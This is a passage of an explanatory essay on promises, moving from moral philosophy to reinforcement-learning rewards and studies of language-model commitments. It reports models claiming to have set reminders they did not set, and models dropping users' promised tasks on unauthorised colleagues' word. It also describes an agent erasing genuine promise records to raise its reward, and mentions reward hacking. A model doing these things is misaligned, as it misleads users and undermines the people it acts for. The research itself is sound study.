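Portmore answers with a theory he calls *Kantsequentialism*, which combines a ranking of outcomes with much of Kant's view about the value of persons. People have a worth that calls for respect, and respecting them requires aiming not to treat them as mere means, which is roughly to use them in ways they could reasonably refuse. Given this aim, we should generally prefer outcomes in which we don't treat anyone as a mere means, and an act is right if no alternative has an outcome we should prefer. So the ranking explains why an act is right, but respect for persons explains the ranking. Howard had argued that reasons that come from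 a person's value can't come from preferences about outcomes. Portmore replies that they can come from both, just as water can come from both a spring and the pipe that carries it.

Kant's view also helps explain why we subtract 5 for a broken promise instead of adding 5 for a kept one. Adding 5 would give the same verdict, since helping Ana would be worth 15 and helping Ben 11, but it would also give you a reason to make easy promises in order to keep them. Kant distinguished things we should bring about from things we should respect if they exist. The value of persons, for example, doesn't require us to create as many people as possible. Promises seem similar, since we should keep the ones we make but needn't make more of them.

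However, Portmore applies this theory mainly to using people. He explains why Joe may break his promise to Mark to keep two others by appealing to Joe's special responsibility for his own promises, and he accepts that this explanation focuses on the agent. He could answer Howard's objection in the case of promises by saying that respect for Ana requires you to aim at keeping your word to her, so you should prefer the outcome in which you do.

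But if respect for Ana requires you to keep your word, that seems to explain why you should help her without mentioning any preference. Portmore thinks the preference is still needed because all action aims at making the world go a certain way. Muñoz could say that keeping your word is simply how you respect her. The ranking does help explain why you may break the promise when Ben would gain 500. Portmore rejects Kant's claim that people's worth is beyond comparison, partly because he thinks it would forbid killing in self-defence. This lets him weigh respect against other aims. But Ross can also explain why you may break the promise, by weighing one duty against another.

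### Ana's side of the promise

A penalty for breaking promises doesn't capture some of their features, such as the fact that you owe the duty to a particular person. Suppose you promise Ana that you will help Dora. A ranking that subtracts 15 for breaking the promise gives the same total whether you made it to Ana or to Dora.

A more detailed ranking can reflect the difference between Ana and Dora. We can rank outcomes in which you apologise to Ana above those in which you apologise only to Dora. Ana may also demand that you keep your word, but a neighbour should not, so we can penalise such demands in the neighbour's ranking but not in Ana's. The fact that you made the promise to Ana explains each person's ranking, while none of the rankings explains the others.

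Ana can also release you from your promise, which removes the penalty for staying away. This has to depend on what she decides, not what she wants. The penalty remains if she says that she would hardly mind your staying away but isn't letting you off, and it disappears if she says that she would love you to come but you are free to help Ben. It must also remain if you got her to release you by pretending to be ill. We could penalise the lie as well, but we would need to keep the original penalty because you still owe her the afternoon. So before we can construct the ranking, we need to know when Ana has validly used her authority to release you, and that authority explains why the penalty applies in some cases and not others.

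The last feature appears when you rightly break a promise. Suppose Ben is badly hurt and would gain 500 if you took him to hospital. With a penalty of 15 for breaking your promise, helping him is worth 485 and helping Ana is worth 10, so you should help Ben. Most people think you should still apologise to Ana. We can reproduce this duty by subtracting another 3 if you never apologise, provided that the burden of apologising is less than 3.

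Portmore's explanation of regret partly explains the apology, because you sacrificed the aim of keeping your promise. But suppose Cara would also have gained 10 from your afternoon, and you had promised her nothing. You may regret that you couldn't help her too, but you don't owe her an apology. The sacrifice doesn't explain this difference, because you can sacrifice something valuable without wronging or letting down anyone in particular. You owe Ana an apology because you had given her your word.

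The ranking still does better here than one rival. Frances Kamm suggests that if we may kill to save enough lives, the exception is part of the rule against killing. If we treated promises the same way, the rule might forbid breaking them unless at least 100 units of good were at stake. You would then comply with the rule by taking Ben to hospital, and it would be unclear why you should apologise. On Ross's view, your duty to Ana is outweighed but still in force, so the promise explains both why you would normally have to go and why you should apologise when you don't.

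### Contact with value

Ross's explanation is simple in each case, but it leaves us with several separate duties. Lovett and Riedener (2024), in *Commonsense morality and contact with value*, look for something these duties have in common. They count as a value anything that gives us a reason, for its own sake, to do or feel something, such as the beauty of a painting or the badness of a pain. They claim that if you are in *contact* with a value, your reasons to respond to it are stronger.

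Contact requires more than a causal connection. If your ancestors met while admiring a church, you wouldn't exist without its beauty, but this doesn't give you a special reason to admire the church. Lovett and Riedener therefore define contact using dispositions. When a fragile vase shatters, its fragility is manifest in the shattering, but not in the shopkeeper's scolding. You are in contact with a value when one of your dispositions is manifest in it, or when the value is manifest in your experiences, attitudes or actions.

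In one of their examples, you turn without checking your mirror properly and break a cyclist's leg. Anyone has some reason to help a person with a broken leg, but this injury manifests your carelessness, so your reason is stronger, much as Riedener and Schwind think a promise multiplies a reason you already had. This also explains why you should pay for the cyclist's medical care but not his marriage counselling, since his marital problems are also bad but you had nothing to do with them.

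Gratitude works similarly. We all have some reason to want kind people to do well. If someone protects you from a man who is harassing you at night, you experience her kindness directly, so you have a stronger reason to help her than other people do. If she helps you only to get something in return, you experience her self-interest, which gives nobody a reason to help her.

For promises, Lovett and Riedener start from the promisee's interests, without deciding which interest matters most. If the most important one is the interest in having expectations met, Ana's expectation gives you a reason to help her. Your ability to make promises is manifest in that expectation, so the reason is stronger for you than for others. If you break the promise, you are still in contact with the interest you frustrated. That is why, if you promised to collect a friend from the airport and didn't, you should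 pay for her taxi.

Unlike the rankings, this account treats Ana's loss as equally bad from everyone's point of view, but you have more reason to respond to it because you caused it. Lovett and Riedener also think we have a reason to avoid coming into contact with bad things, which could explain why Abe should worry more about his own breach than about Bert's. A consequentialist could use this idea to justify the weights of 15 and 5. But Lovett and Riedener think some values call for respect or appreciation rather than promotion.

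The account explains why you should make amends to Ana but not to Cara after taking Ben to hospital. Both missed out on your help, but only Ana had an expectation that you created. The account has more trouble if Ana has forgotten your promise. She then has no expectation to frustrate, so there is no reason that contact could strengthen. Lovett and Riedener would have to appeal to a different interest, such as the interest Owens describes in having authority over what others do.

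Contact probably doesn't explain why you owe the duty to Ana in particular, either. Suppose Ben overhears your promise and plans to catch you at her house. Your ability to make promises is manifest in his expectation too, but you promised him nothing, and he can't release you. Lovett and Riedener could say that you are in closer contact with Ana's expectation. That would make your reason to satisfy hers stronger, but it wouldn't explain why Ana has the power to release you and Ben has none.

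Someone can stop expecting you to keep a promise without releasing you from it. If you promised Ana you would come and a neighbour wrongly tells her you aren't, she may stop expecting you, but you still have to go. Contact with value therefore seems to explain reparation better than it explains promising. When you break someone's leg, the injury gives you a reason to help, and your carelessness makes that reason stronger. A promise also gives the other person a say in what you must do, which a stronger reason to serve her interests does not.

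## Rewards over states and rewards over histories

The difference between ranking states and ranking histories arises in *reinforcement learning*, a way of training computer programs. The program, called an agent, tries out acts, receives a number called a reward after each one, and learns to collect as much reward as possible. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of the field, proposed in 2004 that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising expected total reward. If he is right, some way of assigning rewards must capture the goal of keeping promises.

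### The promise as two turns

Researchers usually describe the agent's situation as a *Markov decision process*. It consists of a set of states, a set of acts and, for each state and act, the probability of every possible next state. The agent acts, receives a reward, moves to the next state and acts again. The process is called Markov because the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state and act, not on how the agent got there. A *Markov reward* is likewise a number that depends only on the current state, the act and the next state.

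A *policy* is a rule that picks an act for every state. We compare policies by adding up the rewards they lead to, usually after multiplying a reward that comes t turns from now by γ^t, where γ is a *discount factor* between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 2 now and one of 10 on the next turn add up to 2 + 0.9 × 10 = 11.

Ana's case has two turns. In the morning you either promise to help her in the afternoon or say nothing. In the afternoon you help Ana or help Ben. As before, suppose the physical state in the afternoon is the same whatever you did in the morning. Let *p* be the reward for promising and *q* the reward for saying nothing. Let *a* be the reward for helping Ana and *b* the reward for helping Ben.

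| Morning | Afternoon | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Promise | Help Ana | *p* + γ*a* |
| Promise | Help Ben | *p* + γ*b* |
| Say nothing | Help Ana | *q* + γ*a* |
| Say nothing | Help Ben | *q* + γ*b* |

If you promised, you should help Ana, so *p* + γ*a* must be greater than *p* + γ*b*, which means that *a* is greater than *b*. If you said nothing, you should help Ben, so *q* + γ*b* must be greater than *q* + γ*a*, which means that *b* is greater than *a*. No values of *a* and *b* satisfy both requirements, and setting γ to 0 doesn't help, because the afternoon would then count for nothing and the two totals in each case would be equal.

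The total includes the morning's reward, *p* or *q*, but that reward is the same whichever person you help later, so it doesn't affect which choice earns more. Giving the agent a memory doesn't change this. An agent that remembered the morning could follow the policy of helping Ana only after a promise, but if *b* is greater than *a*, it would always earn more by helping Ben.

### Marking the promise

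We can remove the contradiction by recording in the state whether a promise to Ana is outstanding. The afternoon then has two possible states, and each can have its own rewards. With the earlier penalty of 5, helping Ana earns 10 in both states, and helping Ben earns 6 if the promise is outstanding and 11 if it isn't. If Ana releases you from the promise at noon, the state changes and the penalty no longer applies.

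With two turns, the reward also affects whether to promise at all. Suppose that γ is 1 and that the morning itself earns no reward. Promising leads to 10 at best and saying nothing leads to 11, so the agent would keep any promise it had made but wouldn't make one. That seems right if nobody gains from the promise. If Ana would enjoy looking forward to the afternoon, and this is worth 2, promising leads to 12 and is the better choice.

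Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, point out an even simpler method. Once we know which act we want in each state, we can give +1 for that act and −1 for any other. If the state includes the mark, the method covers Ana's case without any numbers for welfare. But like Portmore's recipe, it starts from the verdicts, so the reward can't be what makes them correct.

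Marking the status of each promise in the state makes the number of states grow exponentially with the number of promises. If each of *n* promises can be open, kept, released or broken, there are 4ⁿ combinations, which is 16 for two promises and 1,048,576 for ten. If the physical situation can also take 100 forms, ten promises produce about 105 million states. An agent that learns a separate value for every state would have to visit each of them, probably many times.

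However, a list of ten promises is only ten lines long. An agent that reads the list can apply what it has learned about one line to the others, since whether you should keep your promise to Ana rarely depends on whether you once kept one to Dora. The million combinations are therefore a much bigger obstacle for methods that treat every state as unrelated to the rest than for methods that generalise.

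If we rewarded whole histories, we would not have to decide what to put on the list. But with four possible acts a turn, there are about a million histories after ten turns and about a trillion after twenty. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) gives this growth as one reason for studying Markov rewards instead. A short list leaves things out, and some of them may matter. Ottoline needs to know which of her two promises came first, and Alice needs to know what she and Brandon understood their meeting to be for. The list must also show favours received and damage done, and whether Ana released you freely or because you lied to her.

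There are formal ways to keep such a list. A *reward machine* has a few internal states that change in response to certain events, and the reward depends on both the machine's state and the agent's act. For one promise, the machine might switch from "nothing owed" to "owed" when you promise to help Ana, and back again when you help her or she releases you. *Linear temporal logic* expresses a goal as a sentence about a whole history, using words such as "always", "eventually" and "until". One such sentence is that whenever you make a promise, you eventually keep it or are released from it. This objective ranks policies by how likely they are to make the sentence true, so the sentence has to include an exception if Ben's injury can justify a breach.

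In *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) compared 17 ways of specifying goals. They found that reward machines and temporal logic can each express a task that the other can't. They also argued that none of the 17 is both the most expressive and easy to optimise with current techniques.

### A forged record

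Suppose you said nothing to Ana in the morning, but someone adds "promise to Ana: open" to your list. The marked state is now the same as if you had promised. Helping Ana earns 10 and helping Ben earns 6, so the reward favours Ana. But you should help Ben, because you made no promise to Ana. If you did promise and someone erased the entry, the reward would favour Ben, but you should help Ana. In both cases the reward depends on the entry even though your duty depends on whether you promised, so the entry is only a record of the reason.

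One could reply that the mark was meant to represent the fact that you promised, not the writing on a list. The designer of a decision process can define its states however she likes, so she can stipulate that the mark is always accurate, which makes forgery impossible by definition. But like a ranking that counts you as "a person who promised", a reward over such states is really a reward over histories.

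Outside such stipulations, agents and people have only records to go on. Someone who finds a note convincingly forged in his own handwriting may reasonably help Ana, but once he learns of the forgery, he stops thinking that he owes her anything. An agent whose reward depends on the entry still gets 10 for helping Ana and 6 for helping Ben, even after it learns that the entry is forged. If it can edit the list, it can also raise its reward for helping Ben from 6 to 11 by first erasing a genuine entry.

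A trainer can avoid some of this by calculating the reward from what really happened. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes rewards an agent could work out from its own observations from rewards supplied by an outside observer. An observer who watched the morning could give a reward of 11 for helping Ben when the entry is forged, and only 6 when the agent has erased a genuine entry.

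The agent can learn to tell forged entries from genuine ones only if they look different. If they look identical and a share *f* of them are forged, helping Ben earns 6 + 5*f* on average, so the agent earns more by helping Ana if fewer than 80% of the entries are forged. Someone who can't remember whether he made a promise faces the same calculation. The agent treats the entry as evidence of a promise, as a sensible person would, but only because the trainer based the reward on whether the promise was actually made, not on the entry.

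### Tasks that no Markov reward can express

The promise to Ana is an instance of a more general problem. Abel and colleagues imagine a designer who has a task in mind and can convey it to a learning agent only through rewards. They consider three kinds of task:

- a set of acceptable policies, where every other policy is unacceptable
- an ordering of policies, in which some may be better than others and some equally good
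- an ordering of *trajectories*, which are sequences of states and acts of a fixed length

A Markov reward expresses a set of acceptable policies if those policies all have the same total reward from the starting state and every other policy has less. Abel and colleagues also consider a looser version, in which the acceptable policies may have different totals as long as each has a higher total than any unacceptable policy. To express either of the two kinds of ordering, the reward must produce totals that follow the order the designer chose.

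Abel and colleagues proved that for each kind of task, there is some environment and some task of that kind that no Markov reward expresses. Their main counterexample has two states, one after the other, with the same two acts available in each. The task is to use each act exactly once, in either order. If we call the acts "promise" and "say nothing" in the first state, and "help Ben" and "help Ana" in the second, the acceptable sequences are promising and then helping Ana, and saying nothing and then helping Ben. In the table above, the totals of these two sequences add up to *p* + *q* + γ*a* + γ*b*, and so do the totals of the other two, so the acceptable sequences can't both have higher totals than the others. They also showed that changing the discount factor, or the probabilities of moving between states, doesn't help.

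Another of their counterexamples matters less for promises. A robot on a grid should always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. Suppose its moves never fail. One policy is to always go left. Another is to go left along the starting row but turn upwards in some square that the robot never enters. The second policy isn't acceptable, but it earns the same total reward as the first. No reward can separate two policies that lead to the same behaviour. Bowling and colleagues find conclusions of this sort unsatisfying, because the goal then depends on things the agent could never experience. The promise case is different, since the agent can experience all four sequences.

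To find out how common the problem is, Abel and colleagues generated 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting, in environments that mostly had four states and three acts. Nearly every setting included some sets that no Markov reward could express, and such sets were more common when the acceptable policies differed more from one another. Random sets are unlike the tasks people usually want done, so we can't infer from the experiment how often a Markov reward would fail to express a real goal. However, "help Ana if you promised, and otherwise Ben" is a realistic goal.

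The same paper also gives an efficient procedure for finding a Markov reward that expresses a given task, or showing that there is none. It works for any finite environment and any task of the three kinds. The procedure turns the task into a list of inequalities between totals and checks whether any numbers satisfy them all. For Ana and Ben, the list contains both *a* > *b* and *b* > *a*, so the procedure would show that no Markov reward expresses the task.

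The original theorem is only that some environments have a set of acceptable policies that no Markov reward expresses. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) informally restates it as holding for every finite environment. That can't be right as worded, because in an environment with only one state, we can express any set of acceptable policies by giving 1 for every acceptable act and 0 for the others.

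### The axiom that a promise violates

Bowling and colleagues ask which preferences a Markov reward can represent, and their answer is a list of conditions. They start with preferences between histories, and between lotteries that lead to different histories with certain probabilities. The first four conditions are the standard axioms of expected utility theory, from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern:

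1. *Completeness*: of any two lotteries, you prefer one or are indifferent.
2. *Transitivity*: if you like A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, you like A at least as much as C.
3. *Independence*: mixing the same third lottery, with the same probability, into both options doesn't change which you prefer.
4. *Continuity*: if B falls between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

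Preferences that meet these four conditions can already be represented by a reward, but that reward may depend on the whole history. The reward for a step is how much that step adds to the value of the history. Suppose promising and saying nothing are both worth 0 in themselves. After a promise, helping Ana adds 10 and helping Ben adds 6. After silence, helping Ana adds 10 and helping Ben adds 11. Bowling and colleagues note that computing such a reward generally requires a complete memory of what has happened.

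To get a Markov reward they add a fifth axiom, *Temporal γ-Indifference*. Let *t* be a single step, such as making a promise, and let γ(*t*) be a discount factor for that step, between 0 and 1. For all histories or lotteries A and B, you must be indifferent between these two gambles:

- "*t*, then A" with probability 1/(1 + γ(*t*)), and otherwise B
- "*t*, then B" with probability 1/(1 + γ(*t*)), and otherwise A

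In terms of values, this means that

*U*(*t*, then A) − *U*(*t*, then B) = γ(*t*) × [*U*(A) − *U*(B)].

So an earlier step can shrink or eliminate the difference between two futures, but it cannot reverse which is better. Bowling and colleagues proved that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if they can be represented by a Markov reward with discount factors of this kind.

The preference "Ana after a promise, otherwise Ben" violates the axiom. Let A be an afternoon of helping Ana, worth 10 with nothing before it, and B an afternoon of helping Ben, worth 11, so *U*(A) − *U*(B) is −1. After a promise the values are 10 and 6, so the difference is 4. The axiom then requires γ(promise) to be −4, which is not between 0 and 1. Changing the values of the afternoons with nothing before them doesn't help. If helping Ana were better there, the preference would reverse after saying nothing,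 and γ would have to be negative for that step instead.

The gambles show this without a formula. If γ(promise) is 1, each gamble is a fair coin toss. With the first coin, you promise to help Ana and then help her, or you promise nothing and help Ben. With the second, you promise to help Ana but then help Ben, or you promise nothing and help Ana. You do what you should on both sides of the first coin and on neither side of the second. Anyone who cares about promises will prefer the first coin, but the axiom requires indifference.

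This doesn't make caring about promises irrational. The preference for helping Ana only after a promise satisfies the first four axioms, as the values 10, 6, 10 and 11 show, and those are the ones decision theorists usually offer as requirements of rationality. The fifth is the condition preferences must meet for the agent to be able to ignore the past.

Adding the mark satisfies the axiom, because an afternoon with an open promise and an afternoon without one are now different experiences, so each can have its own ranking. But the axiom applies to every possible sequence of steps, including one in which you say nothing in the morning and find an open promise on the list in the afternoon. The reward must favour Ana in that sequence too, unless saying nothing has a discount factor of 0, which would make you indifferent to everything after it. The theorem therefore implies that a Markov reward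 using the mark can't treat the forged record correctly.

Later work has relaxed some of these conditions. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) drop continuity, so one goal can have absolute priority over another. Rewards then become lists of numbers compared in order, with each later number mattering only if all the earlier ones tie. This would suit someone who thinks that no benefit could justify breaking a promise, since the first number could count breaches and the second welfare. But their theorem needs an axiom they call *Memorylessness*, which requires each past event either to leave your preferences about what follows unchanged or to make you indifferent to all of it. A promise to Ana does neither, because it reverses your preference between helping her and helping Ben. So even a reward with absolute priorities needs the mark.

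History can matter even when no one has made a promise. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) combines goals that discount the future at different rates. Suppose an agent gives each of two goals a weight of 1 today, and the first loses half its weight each day while the second loses a tenth. In three days the weights will be about 0.13 and 0.73. An agent that reset both weights to 1 every morning would keep abandoning its own plans. To stick to them, it must know how long ago it started, which is a fact about the past.

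### What a reward can stand for

Even if a reward matches our verdicts, we still have to explain what its numbers mean. Abel and Ho compare a reward to notation whose meaning is the preference it represents. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself, because multiplying every value by ten or adding a constant to all of them would preserve the same preferences.

Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, ask which moral ideas a reward could represent. They rule out rightness, because rewards come in degrees and an act is simply right or wrong. In a decision process, rightness fits better with the best policy, and an act is right if that policy includes it. A reward could instead represent how good an act is in some respect, or how strong a reason there is for it.

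They see two problems with treating a reward as a reason. There are usually several reasons for and against an act, but a standard reward gives the act only one number. Reasons also come in different kinds, such as promises and harms, and it isn't obvious that we can always add them up. As with the earlier rankings, a single number can hide the fact that an act breaks a promise.

Using several rewards partly solves this. Knoks and Slavkovik discuss a system by Manel Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues that has one reward for each value and ranks the values in a fixed order, so the agent maximises the first, then the second, and so on. Knoks and Slavkovik object that the importance of moral considerations varies from case to case. If you can either keep a dinner promise or save a drowning child, you should save the child. But if we therefore rank children's welfare above promises, you would also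 have to break the promise to give a child a slightly better afternoon.

Separate rewards don't help with the past, though. If one Markov reward counts welfare and another counts broken promises, the second still can't depend on whether helping Ben breaks a promise unless the state records the promise. A single reward over histories can favour the right act, but it combines all the reasons into one number.

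### Agents that use reasons directly

*Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (Dargasz, 2025), a master's thesis at Saarland University, describes an agent that represents moral reasons as rules instead of rewards. The agent's design builds on the philosopher John Horty's logic of *default rules*, which link a fact to a conclusion that holds unless something stronger defeats it. The agent also has a priority order over its rules.

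In Dargasz's example, a robot has to deliver a package across a narrow bridge. People walk on the bridge, and some fall into the water. Under one rule, if someone is on the bridge, the robot must not push them off. Under another, if someone is in the water, it must rescue them. At each step, the robot works out which rules apply and whether it can obey them all. If it can't, it follows the one with higher priority, and if neither has priority, it picks at random.

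The robot starts with no rules and learns them from a *moral judge*, which could be a group of people or, as in Dargasz's experiments, another program. When the robot does something wrong, the judge tells it what it should have done and why, for example "rescue, because there is a person in the water". The robot adds this rule if it is new and ranks it above the rules it had just been following. Reinforcement learning still trains the robot to carry out each duty, such as reaching the person in the water quickly, but the robot no longer relies on the reward to settle conflicts between duties. A prototype learned the rules and acted on them in small simulated worlds, although the thesis reports limitations.

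The rules for your free afternoon might be "if you promised Ana, help Ana" and "if Ben would gain more, help Ben", with the first ranked higher. If you made no promise, only the second applies. These rules keep the promise separate from Ben's benefit, and an agent following them can cite the promise when asked why it helped Ana. The promise is still a reason when something overrides it, so a further rule could require an apology.

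Such rules have more trouble taking account of amounts. One extra unit for Ben should not defeat your promise, but 500 units should, and a fixed order treats both cases the same way. We could add a higher-ranked rule for serious injuries, but only if we had foreseen them. An agent can also learn the wrong ranking from feedback. Suppose it promised Ana the afternoon and the judge says that it should have helped Ben, who was bleeding. If the only relevant fact the agent can perceive about Ben is that he would gain more, it will rank his gain above promises from then on, however small the gain. Dargasz acknowledges that neglecting consequences and their probabilities is a problem, and suggests that future work use expected outcomes to set priorities.

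Rules also don't solve the problem of the past by themselves. The robot learns which moral facts hold from labels on the current state, such as "person in the water", and the judge's feedback must cite one of these labels. So a judge who remembers your promise to Ana couldn't give it as the reason for helping her unless the afternoon's labels recorded it. A forged label would also mislead the robot, just as a forged entry misleads an agent that follows rewards. One remedy would be to compute the labels from a log of everything that has happened so far, rather than from the present scene alone. The rules wouldn't need to change.

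## Scoring AI responses one at a time

A log of past events affects training only if whoever gives the feedback consults it. This is also true of language models, the programs behind chatbots, because much of their training uses *response-level scores*, which are numbers or preferences that someone gives to one reply, not to a whole exchange.

### How a reply gets its score

People read a conversation and two possible replies, then choose the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a *reward model*, a second program that can then score any reply. In the standard version, which Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) describe in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, the reward model takes an input *x* and a reply *y* and produces a number *r*(*x*, *y*). Training adjusts these numbers until σ(*r*(*x*, *y*⁺) − *r*(*x*, *y*⁻)) matches how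 often people prefer *y*⁺ to *y*⁻, where σ turns any difference into a probability. If one reply scores 8 and the other 6, the formula predicts that people will choose the first about 88% of the time.

The language model then writes a group of replies to the same input. Each reply's *advantage* is its score minus the group's average, and training makes replies with a positive advantage more likely. If four replies score 8, 5, 5 and 2, their advantages are 3, 0, 0 and −3.

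The input *x* can be a single question or a long conversation. In one of Baldo and colleagues' tasks, a model writes a counsellor's next reply to a patient, and the reward model learned from clinical psychologists' preferences. *Loyal Agents* (2026), which trains models to protect the interests of the people they act for, scores several candidate replies to a prompt containing the conversation so far. A *scorer*, meaning a human rater or a reward model, may therefore have a lot of information about what happened before the reply, and a response-level score can reflect it.

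### When the promise is made

Suppose a user asks a chatbot to remind her tomorrow at nine to pay the rent, and it answers that it will. If the chatbot runs only when she sends a message, it can't send the reminder. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) calls this an *empty commitment*, a promise of later action that nothing in the system's tools or set-up can carry out. Anyone who knows the set-up can detect the fault as soon as the reply appears.

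The wording of "I'll remind you at nine" doesn't show whether the promise is empty. The promise is sound if the model has a scheduler and uses it before replying. If the model has a scheduler but doesn't use it, it could have kept the promise, but no reminder will come. If it has no scheduler, it can't keep the promise. A rater who sees only the words would have to give the same score in all three cases.

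Tang and colleagues wrote or collected 293 requests that invite a promise, such as to send a reminder, watch for an event, have someone call back, or remember a fact for next time. They tried each request in five set-ups. One had no tools, and another had basic tools such as a clock and document search. The other three each added one ability to the basic tools: scheduling, memory, or passing a request to a human team. Four small open-weight models with 8 to 14 billion parameters wrote 23,440 replies.

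When the models had no tools and no information about their set-up, 45.9% of their replies failed. Of all replies, 37.2% contained an empty commitment, and 8.7% claimed that the model had done something it had not, such as setting a reminder. In another 41.2%, the model openly declined or explained how the user could do the task. When the models had a scheduler, 14.8% of their replies failed.

GPT-6.1 Sol, a much more capable OpenAI model, failed in only 4.4% of its replies in the set-up without tools. However, it also judged every model's replies, including its own, and ran with different settings from the small models. Its lead over the small models is large enough that much of it is probably real, but we can't tell exactly how much comes from greater capability.

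The 45.9% figure also needs some caution. Compared with 400 human labels, the automatic checker found 92% of the failures, but people agreed with only 69% of the failures it flagged. If every disputed flag were wrong, the rate would still be at least 31.5%. Slightly more than half of the requests came from hand-written templates, because real chat logs contained almost no suitable requests. In the set-up without tools, the models failed on 51.7% of the templates but only 26.2% of the requests from a collection of voice-assistant commands. The study therefore shows that small models often make empty promises when people ask for later action, but it does not show that nearly half of ordinary chats contain one.

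Telling the models what they could and couldn't do between messages lowered the failure rate to 25.0% when they had no tools, but made no difference when they had a scheduler. Checking each finished reply against the set-up, and having the model rewrite any that failed, lowered the rate by 42.5 percentage points without tools and by 12.5 points with a scheduler. The check uses one reply, the tool calls behind it and a description of the system, so scoring replies one at a time can catch this fault.

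Whether a promise is empty depends on what the system can do now, not on anything that happened earlier. A promise can pass the check and still be broken later. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) shows that a sincere-sounding commitment reveals little about whether a model will keep it. Before each test, the experimenters asked a model whether it would comply, and a judge rated its commitment from 1 to 5. Every run scored at least 4, and the models' averages ranged from 4.90 to 4.98. Under pressure, the three models then failed to comply in 6.2%, 2.9% and 5.5% of runs. Because the scores hardly varied, they could not identify the runs that would end in a violation. A more specific question might have predicted violations better, but the study didn't try one.

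### When the promise falls due

When a promise falls due, the scorer needs to know what the system promised, to whom, and whether anyone with the right to release the system from the promise has done so. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2026) studies this in simulated workplace chats. Alice asks a shared assistant to book a room once an agenda is final, and the assistant agrees. In some chats, someone then cancels the booking. Later, an automatic message announces that the agenda is final.

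Under this rule, only Alice, someone she names, or someone the company's policy authorises can release the assistant. A manager can't do so just by outranking her. If a colleague says Alice has cancelled, the assistant should ask her, and if a colleague says the room is closed, it should check.

The experiment comes close to the change-only-the-past test. The researchers wrote the assistant's promise themselves, in the same words each time, and varied who cancelled, how, and how long ago. They combined 15 versions of the cancellation with two policies, two lengths of delay, eight kinds of task and three wordings, for 1,440 episodes. They used 1,080 of these to test six models.

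A model can make two opposite errors. It can carry out a promise after a valid release, or drop a promise because someone with no right to cancel it said so. Wei and colleagues measured both, because a model can avoid the first error by never booking the room, or the second by always booking it. The table shows the results, as percentages of runs, when the company had no stated policy about who could cancel.

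| Model | Acted after a valid release | Dropped the promise on the word of someone with no right to cancel, without asking | Dropped the promise though nobody had cancelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 67 | 18 | 8 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 53 | 19 | 8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 61 | 64 |
| gpt-6-luna | 21 | 58 | 36 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 4 | 64 | 31 |
| gpt-6.1-sol | 0 | 28 | 17 |

The last column is a baseline for forgetting: it shows how often each model drops a promise when no one cancels it. Llama drops promises about equally often whether or not anyone cancels, so its 61% is weak evidence of whom it obeys. Qwen3.8-27B drops them about twice as often after an invalid cancellation as when no one cancels. When a colleague directly told Qwen not to bother, it dropped the promise in 89% of runs, and gpt-6.1-sol did so in 83%.

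Most models also handled the reverse case badly. When Alice cancelled the booking and a colleague then said to go ahead, five of the six models followed the colleague in at least 67% of runs. The sixth, gpt-6.1-sol, did so in 8%.

The announcement that the agenda is final is the same in every episode, whatever happened before, and so is a natural reply, "I've booked the room." Whether that reply is right depends on the earlier messages. Alice's request comes seven steps before the announcement in the short episodes and 26 steps before it in the long ones. A scorer who received only the latest ten steps could therefore judge the reply in a short episode but not in a long one, where they would see neither the request nor the cancellation.

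Having the messages isn't always enough. Qwen3.5-9B often acknowledged Alice's cancellation and then booked the room anyway a few turns later. Wei and colleagues tested which missing information would prevent each error. Telling the models in one sentence that only the promisee or someone she names can release the promisor lowered gpt-6.1-sol's rate of invalid drops from 28% to 7%, but hardly changed how often the smaller models acted after a valid release. Giving the models a note of each open promise and the person it was owed to raised the share of runs in which Gemma acted after a valid release from 53% to 74%, because the note still listed the promise as open after Alice had cancelled it. When the note also recorded the release, the share fell to 32%.

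Wei and colleagues then let five of the models keep their own ledger of promises. Without a policy, four of the five almost never acted after a valid release. But all five recorded invalid cancellations as releases, in 42% to 85% of runs, and then followed the ledger. With both the ledger and a one-paragraph policy on who may cancel, gpt-6-luna handled 83% of cases correctly, compared with 49% with the policy alone. The other four improved by 4 to 10 points, within the margin of error.

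A scorer also needs an accurate record of each promise and a rule for who can change it. If a reward model reads the whole chat but gives higher scores to responses that obey whoever spoke last, training on those scores will teach the language model to let Alice's colleagues cancel her requests.

The episodes are scripted, in English, and mostly run once each. One type of task left out the text the assistant was supposed to post, which raised some models' forgetting rates, but the main pattern remained when the researchers removed those tasks.

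### Between saying and doing

Someone who scores a promise when it is made doesn't yet know whether the promisor will keep it. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the nine language models tested broke their publicly announced promises in 56.6% of scenarios.

The 56.6% figure is the average rate of broken promises across models, whose individual rates ranged from 29.4% to 68.2%. The researchers used six simple games with three to five players. In each scenario, the prompt stated what the model and the other players had publicly announced, then asked what the model would actually do. The model hadn't chosen its announcement. The researchers covered every possible combination of announcements, took the most common of five answers in each scenario, and counted a broken promise whenever that answer differed from the assigned announcement.

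The rules also gave the model the goal of maximising its own payout. Suppose three players each have 5 tokens and can put them into a pool, which grows by half and is then split equally. If all three contribute everything, each gets 7.5. If one player announces a contribution of 5 but contributes nothing, while the others contribute everything, she ends up with 10 and they get 5 each. She gains 2.5, but the group's total falls from 22.5 to 20. Shi and colleagues call this a *selfish* deviation.

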